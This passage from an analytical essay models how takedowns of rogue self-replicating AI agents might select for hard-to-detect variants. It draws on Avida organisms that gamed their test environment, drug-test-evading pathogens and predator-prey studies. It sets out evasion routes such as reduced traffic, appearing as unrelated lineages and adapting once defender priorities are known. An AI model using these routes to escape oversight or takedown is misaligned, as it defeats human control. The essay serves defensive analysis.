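Copying rates held steady at first, as Ofria intended, then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

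Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates continued to increase. Organisms now performed only sometimes the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so one lucky pass could start a faster lineage.

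The method that finally worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleted any organism as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The anecdote includes no copying rates or number of runs, so it can't show how quickly or how often such behaviour evolves. Ofria's rule also removed fast copiers rather than noisy ones, but that makes the anecdote a useful test of the idea that defenders should rank lineages by growth rate. The survivors were fast copiers whose speed the test didn't detect. Their survival required only variation and a test that differed from ordinary conditions, not intelligence or any intention to deceive.

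*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, cites this kind of simulation as a model for how AI agents might avoid elimination. An important difference is that Ofria's organisms faced a test only when they mutated, while defenders could come across a rogue copy on any day it was running. Behaving well half the time would be less useful under constant observation.

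### Infections that tests miss

Doctors often treat only the infections that a test detects, so germs that the test misses are removed less often. Two such cases provide evidence from large populations outside the laboratory.

The most widely used rapid tests for malaria detect a protein called HRP2, but some parasites have lost the gene for it. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* describes a survey of 12,572 people along the country's borders. The researchers estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of cases because of this loss. One deletion of the gene had recently spread through every region they sampled, and they attributed its spread to the policy of testing people and treating those who test positive.

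Losing the gene seems to make the parasite slightly less transmissible. In *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) fitted a transmission model to data from Ethiopia and Eritrea and estimated that a parasite without the gene contributes 96.4% as much to new infections each day as an ordinary one. It still spreads where its lower chance of being treated outweighs this disadvantage, just as the quiet fast variant can outcompete the noisy one despite copying slightly more slowly.

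Diagnosis doesn't explain every case, though. Watson and colleagues note that parasites without the gene also emerged in parts of Peru that had never relied on HRP2 tests. Some other advantage, still unknown, may have helped them there.

Sweden provides a clearer comparison because its counties used different tests for chlamydia. A new variant lacked the piece of DNA that two of the three common tests detect. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, found that the variant made up 20% to 64% of cases in eight counties that had used those two tests, and 7% to 19% in counties that had used the third test, which could detect it.

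In the official figures, the share of positive results fell misleadingly from 7.8% to 6.7% between 2004 and 2006 where laboratories used the two faulty tests, but hardly changed where they used the third. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* reports that investigators discovered the variant while looking into an unexpected 25% drop in recorded cases in one area. Defenders who saw the number of detected AI copies fall could similarly be misled into concluding that their takedowns were working.

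The Swedish comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Herrmann and colleagues pointed out that the variant might have been present for longer in the county with the highest share, and they left open whether it had some advantage besides escaping detection. Unlike the parasites in both infections, a software agent might also be able to find out why its relatives were taken down and change its behaviour.

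### Several small lineages or one large one

How much a fast lineage gains when defenders mistake its branches for separate lineages depends on how steeply they focus on size.

Suppose a fast lineage has 6,000 copies and a slow one has 4,000. Defenders remove 1,000 copies a day with b = 2. If they recognise both lineages correctly, they remove 692 fast copies and 308 slow ones, so the fast lineage loses 11.5% of its copies and the slow one 7.7%.

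If the fast copies look like three unrelated groups of 2,000, the slow lineage appears to be the largest, and defenders remove 571 of its copies but only 429 from the three fast groups combined. The fast lineage's loss falls to 7.1%, while the slow one's rises to 14.3%. If defenders put all their effort into the largest group, they would remove no fast copies.

In general, if a lineage looks like m groups of equal size, its weight in the ranking shrinks by a factor of m^(b−1). At b = 1, the apparent split makes no difference. At b = 2, three apparent groups reduce the weight to a third, and at b = 3 to a ninth. The rules that weight size most steeply should limit a fast lineage most tightly, but they are also the most sensitive to mistakes about which variants are related.

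Defenders could fail to recognise that agents are related even if no agent is trying to mislead them. Descendants of the same agent might behave differently enough to look unrelated if they ended up on different kinds of device or used different language models. Criminal groups create a similar problem deliberately when they rebrand after a takedown.

Lineages would be even harder to define if agents exchanged files, because a copy could then have several ancestors. *Persona Parasitology* makes this point about AI characters, which can mix so freely that a strain may not be stable in the way a biological lineage is. The size of a lineage would then depend partly on where defenders drew its boundaries.

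Inherited markers can sometimes show that variants are related when their behaviour does not. Herrmann and colleagues compared 48 samples of the chlamydia variant from four Swedish counties and three other countries. Five of the genes they examined were identical in all 48, which suggested that the cases belonged to one lineage that had spread recently. Defenders who could examine the files of captured agents might make similar comparisons, but a commenter on *Personality self replicators* argued that defenders would usually see only behaviour. Ofria could track descent because all his organisms lived inside one program, and no defender would have so complete a record.

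### The traces that copying leaves

The main objection to this view is that no lineage can copy quickly and leave no trace. Each copy needs computing power and sends network traffic, and a copy that rents its server or language model also has to pay. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also recounts how some repair programs evolved to sleep forever when researchers capped the processor time they could use. They stayed within the cap by doing nothing, but a rogue agent that did nothing would leave no descendants.

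One commenter on *Personality self replicators* argued that volume alone would expose replicators. The post's author replied that the companies running language models already process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that successful agents would be hard to pick out of that traffic. If 10,000 copies each used a million tokens a day, they would add at most 0.1% to the total. A population a hundred times larger would be much easier to notice. Traces that are noticeable only in bulk would therefore bring back some of the disadvantage of being a large lineage.

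Traces also have to be very revealing before they favour slow copying. Suppose defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each copying event and removing one copy. A faster copier loses more copies, but still gains 0.7 on average each time, so it keeps outgrowing a slower one. Speed becomes a disadvantage only if each copying event leads, on average, to the removal of more than one copy. Defenders could achieve this by following the trace to other members of the lineage. If each event they noticed led them to remove ten copies, they would need to notice only slightly more than one event in ten.

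Some traces depend directly on how fast a lineage replicates. If a population grows steadily and defenders are equally likely to remove young and old copies, the average age of a running copy is 1/r days, whatever the removal rate. That is less than six days at a replication propensity of 0.18 and ten days at 0.10. If every copy opened its own account, a fast lineage would have mostly new accounts. A commenter who runs an identity service for AI agents reported that suspicious activity came overwhelmingly from cryptocurrency addresses with little history. Many legitimate customers also have new accounts, so defenders who relied on account age alone would raise many false alarms.

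Watching for several kinds of trace could also weaken selection for quietness, because an agent that stopped leaving one kind would still leave the others. Malaria researchers have modelled an equivalent case. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* reports that relying only on tests for the protein HRP2 strongly favours parasites without it, while tests that also look for a second protein, LDH, do not. However, Watson and colleagues explain that LDH tests are less sensitive than HRP2 tests and that manufacturers have not scaled up their production, so most countries still depend mainly on HRP2 tests, which some parasites already evade.

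## The view that design and new escapes matter more than selection by takedown

Both views so far assume that rogue lineages last long enough, and inherit traits reliably enough, for takedowns to change the mix of variants. Sceptics doubt this and expect the traits of rogue AI to depend mostly on how people design AI systems and which systems keep escaping. A capable agent might also adapt by working out what defenders are looking for, without one lineage replacing another.

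### Breeding and going feral

The argument began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which claimed that AI systems in general meet the conditions for natural selection. Inheritance doesn't require exact copying, since a new model can take on traits by imitating an old one or learning from the same data. Hendrycks was uncertain only about how strong selection would be. He expected it to be strong if AI systems adapted quickly, came in many varieties or competed fiercely, and to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at others' expense whether or not they intend to.

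In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are a bare minimum, which a dog breeder's kennel also meets. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places populations on several scales instead of classifying each as Darwinian or not. The scales include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

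Wild animals are near the Darwinian end of most of these scales. AI development is further from it, because engineers make large changes at once and borrow features from unrelated systems. They also choose which systems to keep, with some idea of what the choice will do. Boudry and Friederich think this last difference matters most. People often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so harsh selection made dogs meek, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. Domestication in this sense means only that people control reproduction. It doesn't guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and could build AI weapons.

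A rogue AI that copies itself has escaped that control, or "gone feral" in Boudry and Friederich's terms, so their argument applies better to the systems that rogue agents come from than to the agents themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that attempts to eradicate feral AI would select for evading control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. They disagree with Boudry about how close ecosystem scenarios are, but not about what takedowns would do in one.

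Takedowns fall between breeding and natural selection. Unlike a breeder, who chooses the parents of the next litter, defenders only remove some variants and leave the rest to reproduce, including many they have never seen. Takedowns are closer to what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like, without planning the result.

### Whether design is faster

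Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that evolution in the wild could give AI systems a drive for self-preservation, but only after millions of rounds of selection. At one doubling every three days, a million doublings would take about 8,200 years. Hendrycks imagines several AI generations passing within minutes. That might be possible for systems that edit their own code, but an agent that has to find and break into a new device for each copy would be much slower.

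Changing the mix of existing variants takes far less time. In the earlier example, the quiet fast variant grew from one copy in a hundred to half the population in 66 days, doubling about 14 times. Boudry's estimate therefore gives reason to doubt that takedowns would create new drives, but not that they would make quiet copies more common.

In a forum discussion of self-replicating agents, one commenter called the natural-selection argument "a fairly weak one" and argued that rogue agents would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. The post's author agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, but expected open-source developers to do the designing, by shrinking models and finding ways to run them across many devices.

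Design and selection may differ less in speed than this exchange suggests. Zhou and Freeman expected the next advance in small models to take months, and selection could change the mix of variants over a similar period. Design has an advantage because one new model can copy itself better than anything already in the population. But new designs also add to the variation that selection acts on, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes every new model this way.

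Design could also produce quiet agents before defenders remove anything. Boudry quotes an objection from Müller and his co-authors that online platforms may favour systems that evade filters, while attackers favour systems that are good at attacking. He answers that this is still breeding, even if the breeders have bad intentions. Either way, defenders who found a population full of quiet agents couldn't conclude that takedowns had made it quiet without knowing what the agents were like when they escaped.

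### A population kept going by new escapes

The supply argument is about how often new agents escape. Boudry expects a release eventually, whether accidental or deliberate. Müller and colleagues add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to test for. If escapes continue, newcomers could determine the mix of variants even while defenders are eliminating every lineage.

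For each variant, the number of rogue copies changes from one generation to the next according to

U(t+1) = wU(t) + F

U(t) is the number of copies in generation t, w is the average number of successors each copy leaves, and F is the number of new escapes per generation. If w is below 1, every lineage eventually dies out, but the population settles where new escapes replace the losses:

U = F/(1 − w)

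Cadotte (2026) shows in *Evolutionary AI Control* that such a population persists if escapes continue at a constant rate and can grow without limit if that rate increases.

Suppose five fast agents and five slow ones escape in each generation. Fast copies leave 0.6 successors on average and slow ones leave 0.5. The population settles at 12.5 fast copies (5/0.4) and 10 slow ones (5/0.5), so 56% are fast. If defenders then target fast copies enough to swap these two averages, the fast share falls to 44%.

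The table compares that change with changes in what escapes. w is 0.6 for fast copies and 0.5 for slow ones, except in the second row.

| Situation | Fast copies | Slow copies | Fast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five escapes of each type | 12.5 | 10 | 56% |
| Same escapes, values of w swapped | 10 | 12.5 | 44% |
| Eight fast escapes, two slow | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Two fast escapes, eight slow | 5 | 16 | 24% |
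| Half as many escapes of each type | 6.25 | 5 | 56% |

A popular new model that made most escaped agents fast would therefore change the mix more than a complete reversal of the defenders' priorities. Preventing escapes also reduces the number of copies more than takedowns do. Halving the number of fast escapes halves the number of fast copies. To do the same with takedowns, defenders would have to cut the average number of successors per fast copy from 0.6 to 0.2.

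Selection has little effect here because lineages are short. An escaped fast agent and all its descendants total only 2.5 copies on average, and a slow agent and its descendants total two. If new escapes stopped, the ratio of fast to slow copies would rise by 20% per generation, and the fast share would reach 76% after five generations. By then, the population would have fallen from about 22 copies to one or two.

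In a population this small, chance would also hide much of the effect. If escapes and successors occur at random, slow copies outnumber fast ones in about three out of ten generations, even with the original values of w. Defenders would have to watch for many generations to see whether changing their priorities had shifted the average from 56% to 44%.

A growing supply of new escapes could be more misleading. If companies ran more agents each month and escapes rose by 10% per generation, the rogue population would eventually grow by 10% per generation too. Defenders might take this as evidence that the agents were evolving resistance to takedowns, even though every lineage was still dying out.

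The number of escapes might depend on selection before release. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens when people restrict the copying of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed. One type of system in the model accepts a disadvantage to appear aligned, while another accepts a disadvantage to copy itself outside the channels people control. If the restrictions were severe enough, the benefit of escaping could outweigh the disadvantage. Design and new escapes would then be partly a response to control, which would make the sceptics' distinction between supply and selection less clear.

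### Adapting before any copy is removed

An agent with foresight could become quieter without waiting for defenders to remove its noisier relatives. If it learned that defenders were targeting heavy network traffic, it could send less and tell its relatives to do the same. The whole lineage might become quiet overnight, with no takedowns and no change in any lineage's share of the population.

Müller and his co-authors also expect this kind of adaptation. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could improve itself by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

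Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent that understood its situation could work out what people were selecting for and hide its motives. But they point out that an agent must already be selfish to want to do this, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good objection to some claims about the origin of selfish AI, but it matters less for worms instructed to spread, like those in Zhou and Freeman's tests, because the instructions alone give them a reason to avoid removal.

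The speed of such adaptation depends on how well agents learn. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled a population whose surroundings suddenly change. Only some members already behave in the way that suits the new conditions. With selection alone, the population adapts only as the well-suited lineage outgrows the other. In a second version, the poorly suited lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, then passes the improvement on. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance.

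The population's lost growth shrinks at these long-run rates per generation:

selection alone: 2Δ

with inherited learning: −2 ln(1 − λ)

Δ is the well-suited lineage's initial growth advantage per generation. Learning is faster in the long run if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). If a generation lasts five days, the quiet fast variant's advantage of 0.07 per day gives a rough Δ of 0.35, and learning is faster if each generation closes more than about 30% of the gap.

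If each generation closed 40% of the remaining gap, 92% of the gap would be gone after five generations, or 25 days. Selection would take 66 days, as in the earlier example, or 197 days if the quiet variant began as one copy in a million. Learning avoids this delay because it can work even if no suitable variant exists at the start. It also weakens selection, because the well-suited lineage loses its advantage as the others become more like it.

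In Lo and Zhao's third version, agents try several changes in each generation and keep the best before learning further. On the easiest problems, one attempt typically leaves 37% of the gap, and the best of ten leaves about 5%. Harder problems limit what extra attempts can achieve. If no single change can close more than 30% of the gap, even the best of a thousand attempts in one generation leaves at least 70%.

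These results come from a mathematical model that assumes every change is an improvement and that an outside evaluator can always identify the best one. Lo and Zhao also find that when the evaluator has the wrong target, more attempts bring the agents to the wrong behaviour faster, and selection may take a long time to correct the mistake.

A rogue agent could easily make this kind of mistake. Suppose it thought defenders were looking for heavy traffic when they were actually looking for new accounts. It would reduce its traffic and keep losing copies, while lineages that used old accounts survived. Selection would still matter, because it depends on which copies defenders remove, whatever the agents believe.

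Foresight therefore weakens the Darwinian account, but the defenders' priorities still matter. Agents that know about a priority rule have an incentive to change, and they could begin as soon as defenders announced it. Selection would favor similar changes. If defenders target the largest lineage, its members have a reason to copy more slowly or make their relatives look unrelated. Agents have a reason to be quiet if defenders target the noisiest ones.

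Changes that agents made through foresight would be easier to undo than changes produced by selection. If defenders stopped targeting noisy agents, agents that had gone quiet on purpose could become noisy again the next day. After selection, the noisy lineages might be gone, and their traits would return only through a new escape or a design change.

### When selection would matter again

Selection by takedown matters more when lineages last longer, which in the supply model means that w is closer to 1. In the next table, there are still five escapes of each type, and the two values of w still differ by 0.1.

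| Successors per fast copy | Successors per slow copy | Fast copies | Slow copies | Fast share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 25 | 17 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 250 | 42 | 86% |

In the last row, only 2% of fast copies are new escapes. If defenders reversed the two values of w, the fast share would fall from 86% to 14% in that row, and from 56% to 44% in the first row.

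When w is above 1, lineages can sustain themselves and new escapes matter less over time. If fast copies leave 1.1 successors and slow ones exactly 1, a population that starts with no copies is 74% fast after 20 generations and 96% fast after 50. For selection to matter more than new escapes, escapes have to be few relative to the copies already running, not just few in number. In the first table, halving the escapes left the shares unchanged because it halved the number of copies of both variants.

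Defenders' choice of targets matters most when they remove copies about as fast as new ones are made. If they remove copies much faster than that, lineages are too short for selection to have much effect. If they are much slower, takedowns are too rare to outweigh differences in copying speed, as in the two-variant removal model.

A team with fixed capacity might not stay in that range for long. If copies double every three days, the earlier team that could remove 1,000 copies a day can keep up with a population of at most about 4,300, and a sudden burst of escapes could push the population past that. New escapes would then have created the conditions for selection, even if few agents escaped afterwards.

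For selection by takedown to matter, descendants must also keep the traits that takedowns favoured. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors and shows that their average reproductive success need not rise. Average success reaches the highest attainable level if success has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it.

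Harris uses the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = effect of selection + effect of changes between parent and offspring

In the earlier ten-copy example, selection raised the share of quiet copies from 40% to 60%. If a third of the quiet survivors' offspring then adopted a noisier design, the share would return to 40% and the takedown would have no lasting effect on the mix.

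Harris's model assumes that people decide how much computing power each AI system receives. They couldn't do this for rogue agents, but the equation applies to any population with parents and offspring. Exact copies of model weights would preserve much of what selection favoured, as long as the agents' instructions stayed the same. Agents that rewrite their own text files could lose a favoured trait within a generation, or acquire it without selection.

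## Do hunters take more than a fair share of the common type? Evidence from predators

When defenders remove copies one at a time, targeting the largest lineage counteracts fast copying only if the focus exponent b is above 1, which means that a lineage with twice as many copies loses more than twice as many. For more than a century, biologists have studied whether predators concentrate on common prey in this way.

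### Search images, apostatic selection and switching

In 1960, the ecologist Luuk Tinbergen published a study of small birds hunting camouflaged insects in pine woods. Kamil and Bond (2001), in *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology*, recount that the birds ate fewer insects of a given kind than chance would predict when that kind was scarce, and more when it was common. A small rise in the numbers of one kind could therefore greatly increase how many were eaten. Tinbergen suggested that finding the same kind of prey several times in a row gives a bird a search image, a temporary skill at spotting that kind.

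Two years later, the geneticist Bryan Clarke discussed how predators might preserve the variety of shell patterns in British snails. He used the term apostatic selection for predation that favours rare forms of a species because predators concentrate on the common ones. In 1969 the ecologist William Murdoch introduced the term switching for a predator's habit of taking a disproportionate share of whichever prey is most common. The term usually applies to prey of different species. A predator can switch without a search image, for instance by moving to where the common prey lives.

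To detect switching, ecologists compare what a predator eats with what is available:

c = (eaten₁ / eaten₂) ÷ (available₁ / available₂)

The predator switches if c rises as prey 1 becomes more common relative to prey 2. Suppose it eats equal numbers when there are 50 of each, so c is 1. If there are 80 of prey 1 and 20 of prey 2, and it eats 18 of the first and 2 of the second, c rises to 2.25. In Greenwood and Elton's formula, c rises only when b is above 1, and here b is about 1.6.

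Testing for apostatic selection requires comparing how well the same form survives when it is rare and when it is common. Otherwise, a form might survive well simply because it is harder to see.

Search images are the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because the experimenter has to control the order in which a predator meets its prey. Alexandra Pietrewicz and Alan Kamil did this in 1979 by showing blue jays photographs of tree trunks, half with a camouflaged moth. A jay that pecked at a moth got a piece of mealworm, and one that pecked at bare bark had to wait 30 seconds for the next picture. In some sets of 16 pictures, all eight moths belonged to one species, while other sets had four each of two species, in random order. The jays got better at finding moths during the single-species sets but not during the mixed ones. A taste for one species couldn't explain this, since the jays ate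 mealworm whichever moth they found.

### Other reasons for finding common prey

Tinbergen's birds might simply have returned to the parts of a tree where they had recently fed well, rather than forming search images. They would then have eaten a lot of whatever lived there. Murdoch and his colleagues later found that guppies switched between prey in a similar way, by choosing where to feed.

Tim Guilford and Marian Dawkins proposed another explanation in 1987. A predator that keeps meeting well-hidden prey may slow down and search more carefully, which would improve its chances of finding any hidden prey, not just the kind it has been eating. Kamil and the biologist Alan Bond tested this by showing jays computer images of moths. After a run of one type, the jays became worse at finding a second type that was harder to see than the first. More careful searching should have made them better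 at finding both. When the second type was easier to see, the run made no difference.

The psychologist Kate Plaisted suggested that predators might just forget prey between sightings. Sightings of the same prey are closer together in a run than in a mixed sequence, so a bird has less time to forget each one. But Kamil and Bond report that the time between sightings, up to three minutes, did not affect how likely their jays were to find a moth.

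These explanations have different consequences for rare lineages. If defenders became more careful after meeting a quiet AI agent, they would find more quiet agents of every kind, and being rare would not protect a lineage. If they kept returning to the kind of device where they had found the largest lineage, they would also find more of any rare lineage on those devices. Rarity would protect a lineage only if defenders' skill was specific to the common type, or if they deliberately ranked lineages by size.

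### Blue jays hunting digital moths

Bond and Kamil next let the jays' choices determine which moths reproduced. In an experiment published in 1998, six jays hunted a population of 240 digital moths, 80 of each of three types, which appeared as small patterned triangles on a speckled background. Any moth a jay found counted as dead, and the survivors produced enough offspring to restore the population to 240 the next day.

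The three types soon settled at the same proportions whatever their starting numbers. Bond and Kamil several times removed some of the most common type and added more of a scarcer one, and the population returned to its earlier balance each time. One type, which was somewhat harder to see, settled at a higher number than the others. The more common a type became, the more likely the jays were to find it, which is the negative frequency dependence that the first view requires.

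The experimenters then introduced new types in small numbers. One became more common until the jays learned to look for it, then declined to about the same level as two of the original types. Another was extremely well hidden, and after 50 generations only two of the six jays had learned to find it. It took over the population, and the other types survived only because the experimenters restored each to at least five moths every generation.

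Greenwood and Elton's formula can account for both outcomes. Let V be how noticeable a hidden type is compared with an ordinary one, and R the number of hidden moths for each ordinary moth. The two types are in balance when they lose the same fraction of their numbers, which means that the ratio eaten must equal R:

(V × R)^b = R

With b = 2, this gives R = 1/V². A type 80% as noticeable as its rival settles at about 1.6 times the rival's numbers, and a type only 10% as noticeable settles at 100 times, which leaves about two of the rival in a population of 240. Predators that focus on the common type can therefore preserve variety among prey of similar visibility, but they can't keep a type they rarely see from dominating.

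In the second experiment, the moths could evolve. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, gave each moth a 117-byte string that determined its wing pattern and was passed on through sexual reproduction, with mutation. Four jays hunted 200 moths a day for 100 generations. A moth that the jays overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to be chosen for breeding as an average moth they found. The experimenters repeated the experiment three times from the same, fairly uniform starting population.

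On average, the moths' score for matching the background rose from 0.47 to 0.60, an increase of 29%. Their diversity, measured by how far the average moth differed from a typical one, rose by 95%. Predation had made the moths harder to see, as the second view predicts. It had also made them more varied, which fits the first view's claim that hunters who focus on common types protect rare ones.

Two sets of 200 simulations helped to separate these effects. In one, every moth had the same chance of breeding. In the other, selection favoured well-hidden moths about as strongly as the jays had, regardless of how common their patterns were. The jays' moths ended up better hidden than the moths that bred at random and more varied than those selected only for how well hidden they were. Two of the three jay populations also became more varied than the randomly bred ones, but mutations affecting brightness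 or contrast had suddenly spread in both, so luck may have contributed.

Moths hunted by jays became less well hidden than those selected by the computer. Bond and Kamil explain that when predators concentrate on common patterns, rare moths can survive even if they are only moderately well hidden. Similarly, defenders who focused takedowns on the largest lineage might slow the spread of quiet variants while leaving some noisy ones running.

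The jays' success rate stayed nearly constant over the 100 generations even though the moths were getting harder to see, presumably because the jays were improving too. It did rise and fall about every ten generations, which Bond and Kamil attribute to the jays' attention lagging behind changes in the moths. Out-of-date counts produce similar swings in the two-variant takedown model.

Search images mattered only for the best-hidden moths. The jays were less likely to find one of these the more it differed from the last moth they had caught, but the difference had no clear effect for moths that were easier to see. If takedown teams worked like jays, rarity would mainly protect lineages that were already hard to detect.

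The two experiments show that hunters can give rare types a large enough advantage to keep several types in existence. No type of moth bred faster than another, so neither experiment tested whether predation can cancel an advantage in breeding speed, and how large an advantage it could offset remains unknown.

### Guppies in Trinidad

Male guppies have highly varied colour patterns, which are mostly inherited. In *Frequency-dependent survival in natural guppy populations* (2006), Robert Olendorf, Kimberly Hughes and colleagues tested whether having a rare pattern helps males survive in the wild. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Colorful, rare-patterned male guppies have survival advantage in the wild* describes 34 trials in 19 pools across three streams. At each site, the researchers made one colour pattern rare and another common in half the trials, then reversed them in the other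 half. This let them separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a particular pattern.

After 15 or 17 days, they caught the adult fish again. The survival rate was 84% for males with rare patterns and 69% for males with common ones. Rare males survived at a higher rate in all three streams.

If predators caused all the losses, common males were about twice as likely to be eaten as rare ones, so b was above 1. The value of b depends on how far common males outnumbered rare ones. It would be about 2 if there were two common males for every rare one, and about 1.3 if there were nine.

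Over roughly 16 days, the difference in survival raised the ratio of rare to common males by 22%. A rogue AI variant with a growth advantage of 0.05 per day would gain that much on its rival in four days. But only 1% to 2% of the guppies died each day, and for a given b, the effect of frequency dependence is proportional to the overall removal rate. Defenders who removed 10% of copies a day could therefore have a much greater effect than the guppies' predators.

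The pools contained killifish or pike cichlids, both of which eat guppies, according to Live Science. Hughes suggested that these predators might form search images of common patterns. However, the experiment measured survival rather than attacks, and the researchers acknowledged that male guppies might have changed their behaviour when their pattern became rare or common.

Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *The role of learning by a predator, Rivulus hartii*, tested the predators directly by repeatedly giving male guppies with the same pattern to killifish. The killifish became better at catching them on the first attack. When the researchers switched to a new pattern, the success rate fell, then gradually recovered to its previous best. Learning by predators is therefore a plausible cause of the survival difference, although an unfamiliar pattern protected the guppies only temporarily.

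Mating success can also help rare patterns persist. *Female preference for rare males is maintained by indirect selection* (Potter, Arendt and colleagues, 2023) followed 7,173 guppies over ten generations in a Trinidadian stream, where males had 27 different patterns. Males with rarer patterns had 36% more mates each month and 38% more offspring that survived to join the population. Biologists therefore can't judge the strength of predation from the number of patterns alone. Similarly, variety in a population of rogue AI wouldn't be enough to judge the strength of selection from takedowns, because it might come from new designs or from the different devices that agents run on.

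*Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* reports another field test, which used striped and plain clay salamanders on 100 trays of leaf litter. Each model had half a peanut underneath as a reward. The birds tended to overlook the rarer kind, which supports the idea that predators can give rare prey an advantage outside the laboratory.

### When hunters pick out the odd one

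Some predators instead take disproportionately many of the rare type. Church, Jowers and Allen (1997), in *Does prey dispersion affect frequency-dependent predation by wild birds?*, found this in birds feeding on baits, and the preference was stronger at 100 baits per square metre than at 25. It was also stronger in Southampton than in Aljarafe, in Spain. The researchers thought this might be because the sites differed in how many bird species were present and whether the birds fed in flocks.

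*The influence of density on frequency-dependent food selection* (Weale, Whitwell and Raison, 2000) compared four experiments with wild birds and artificial baits. In the three that used green and brown baits, the birds increasingly favoured the rare colour at densities above 100 baits per square metre. At low densities, they increasingly favoured the common colour in two of these experiments but showed no frequency dependence in the third. In the fourth experiment, the baits differed only in whether they had a red stripe, and the birds showed no preference at any density. Frequency dependence may therefore disappear when predators can't easily tell types apart, and defenders could have the same difficulty with closely related lineages.

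One likely reason predators choose rare prey is that they struggle to concentrate on one animal in a crowd of similar ones, while an animal that looks different is easy to follow. Greenwood (1984), in *The functional basis of frequency-dependent food selection*, discusses how a predator's most efficient behaviour can make selection stronger against either common or rare food, depending on the circumstances. Bond's pigeons took disproportionately many grains of the common type when the grains were hidden against gravel, but favoured the rare type on a plain grey background.

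Defenders might favour removing rare variants if they used software that learned a network's normal activity and flagged anything unusual. On a badly infected network, the software might treat traffic from the largest lineage as normal, so a smaller lineage that behaved differently would stand out. That would make b less than 1. But if most traffic was legitimate, the software would be more likely to flag the agents that behaved least like ordinary programs, whether common or rare.

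### When hunters are full

A predator also has a limited appetite, and it takes time to catch and eat each animal. The ecologist C. S. Holling expressed this limit in 1959 as

number eaten per day = aN / (1 + ahN)

Here N is the number of prey, a is the predator's rate of success when it has nothing else to do, and h is the time it spends on each animal. Dividing by N gives the daily risk to each animal:

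risk = a / (1 + ahN)

Suppose a is 0.1 per day and h is 0.01 days, about 14 minutes. The predator can then eat at most 100 animals a day, so each animal's risk falls as the population grows. The daily risk is about 9% in a population of 100, 5% in a population of 1,000 and less than 1% in a population of 10,000.

This protection doesn't necessarily favour the common type. If one predator hunts two types without preferring either, its limited capacity lowers the risk for both equally, so the risk depends on total numbers and b remains 1. The damselfly larvae studied by Harvey and White fitted a model with a limited feeding rate and no preference between prey.

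The common type gains an advantage if each type has its own predators. If each lineage had its own takedown team and every team removed the same number of copies a day, the largest lineage would lose the smallest share of its copies, as it does when b is 0. An organisation that assigned one team to each lineage could therefore give the largest one an advantage unless it moved staff between teams as the lineages grew.

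### How defenders differ from predators

Each jay had to learn for itself what a new moth looked like, so four of the six could keep missing the best-hidden type after two had learned to see it. But defenders can share a signature as soon as one of them has analysed a copy. This should strengthen the pressure on large lineages, which are likely to be discovered first. If defenders have a 0.1% chance of capturing and analysing any given copy each day, they have about an 8% daily chance of discovering a lineage of 80 copies, but are almost certain to discover one of 8,000 within a day. A lineage that copies quickly would reach a conspicuous size sooner and have less time before all defenders were looking for it.

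Long memories would have the opposite effect. Bond realised in the 1970s that predators can keep a prey population stable only if they go on favouring common prey even when they know every type well. Otherwise, a type that had once been common would get no relief when it became rare, unless predators quickly forgot what it looked like. Defenders can keep signatures for years, so a known lineage could stay easy to recognise after shrinking to a handful of copies. If defenders recognised a fast lineage and a slow one equally well, and removed every copy they recognised, both lineages would have the same removal rate, so b would be 1 and the fast lineage would take over. New lineages would still benefit from being unfamiliar, but only until defenders had analysed a copy.

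Jays favour common types even when they know all of them, partly because their attention is limited. Dukas and Kamil (2001) found that jays detected fewer targets when they searched for two types at once than when they concentrated on one. Alternating between the two types didn't reduce their success. Security software can check a file against many signatures in the same scan, so looking for one known lineage might not make it worse at detecting others. But analysts investigating unfamiliar agents would still have limited time, and if they spent most of it on the largest lineage, they would learn to recognise new lineages more slowly.

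Another difference strengthens the first view. A jay removes one moth with each peck, but defenders who can remove a whole lineage at once don't need to target common lineages out of proportion to their abundance.

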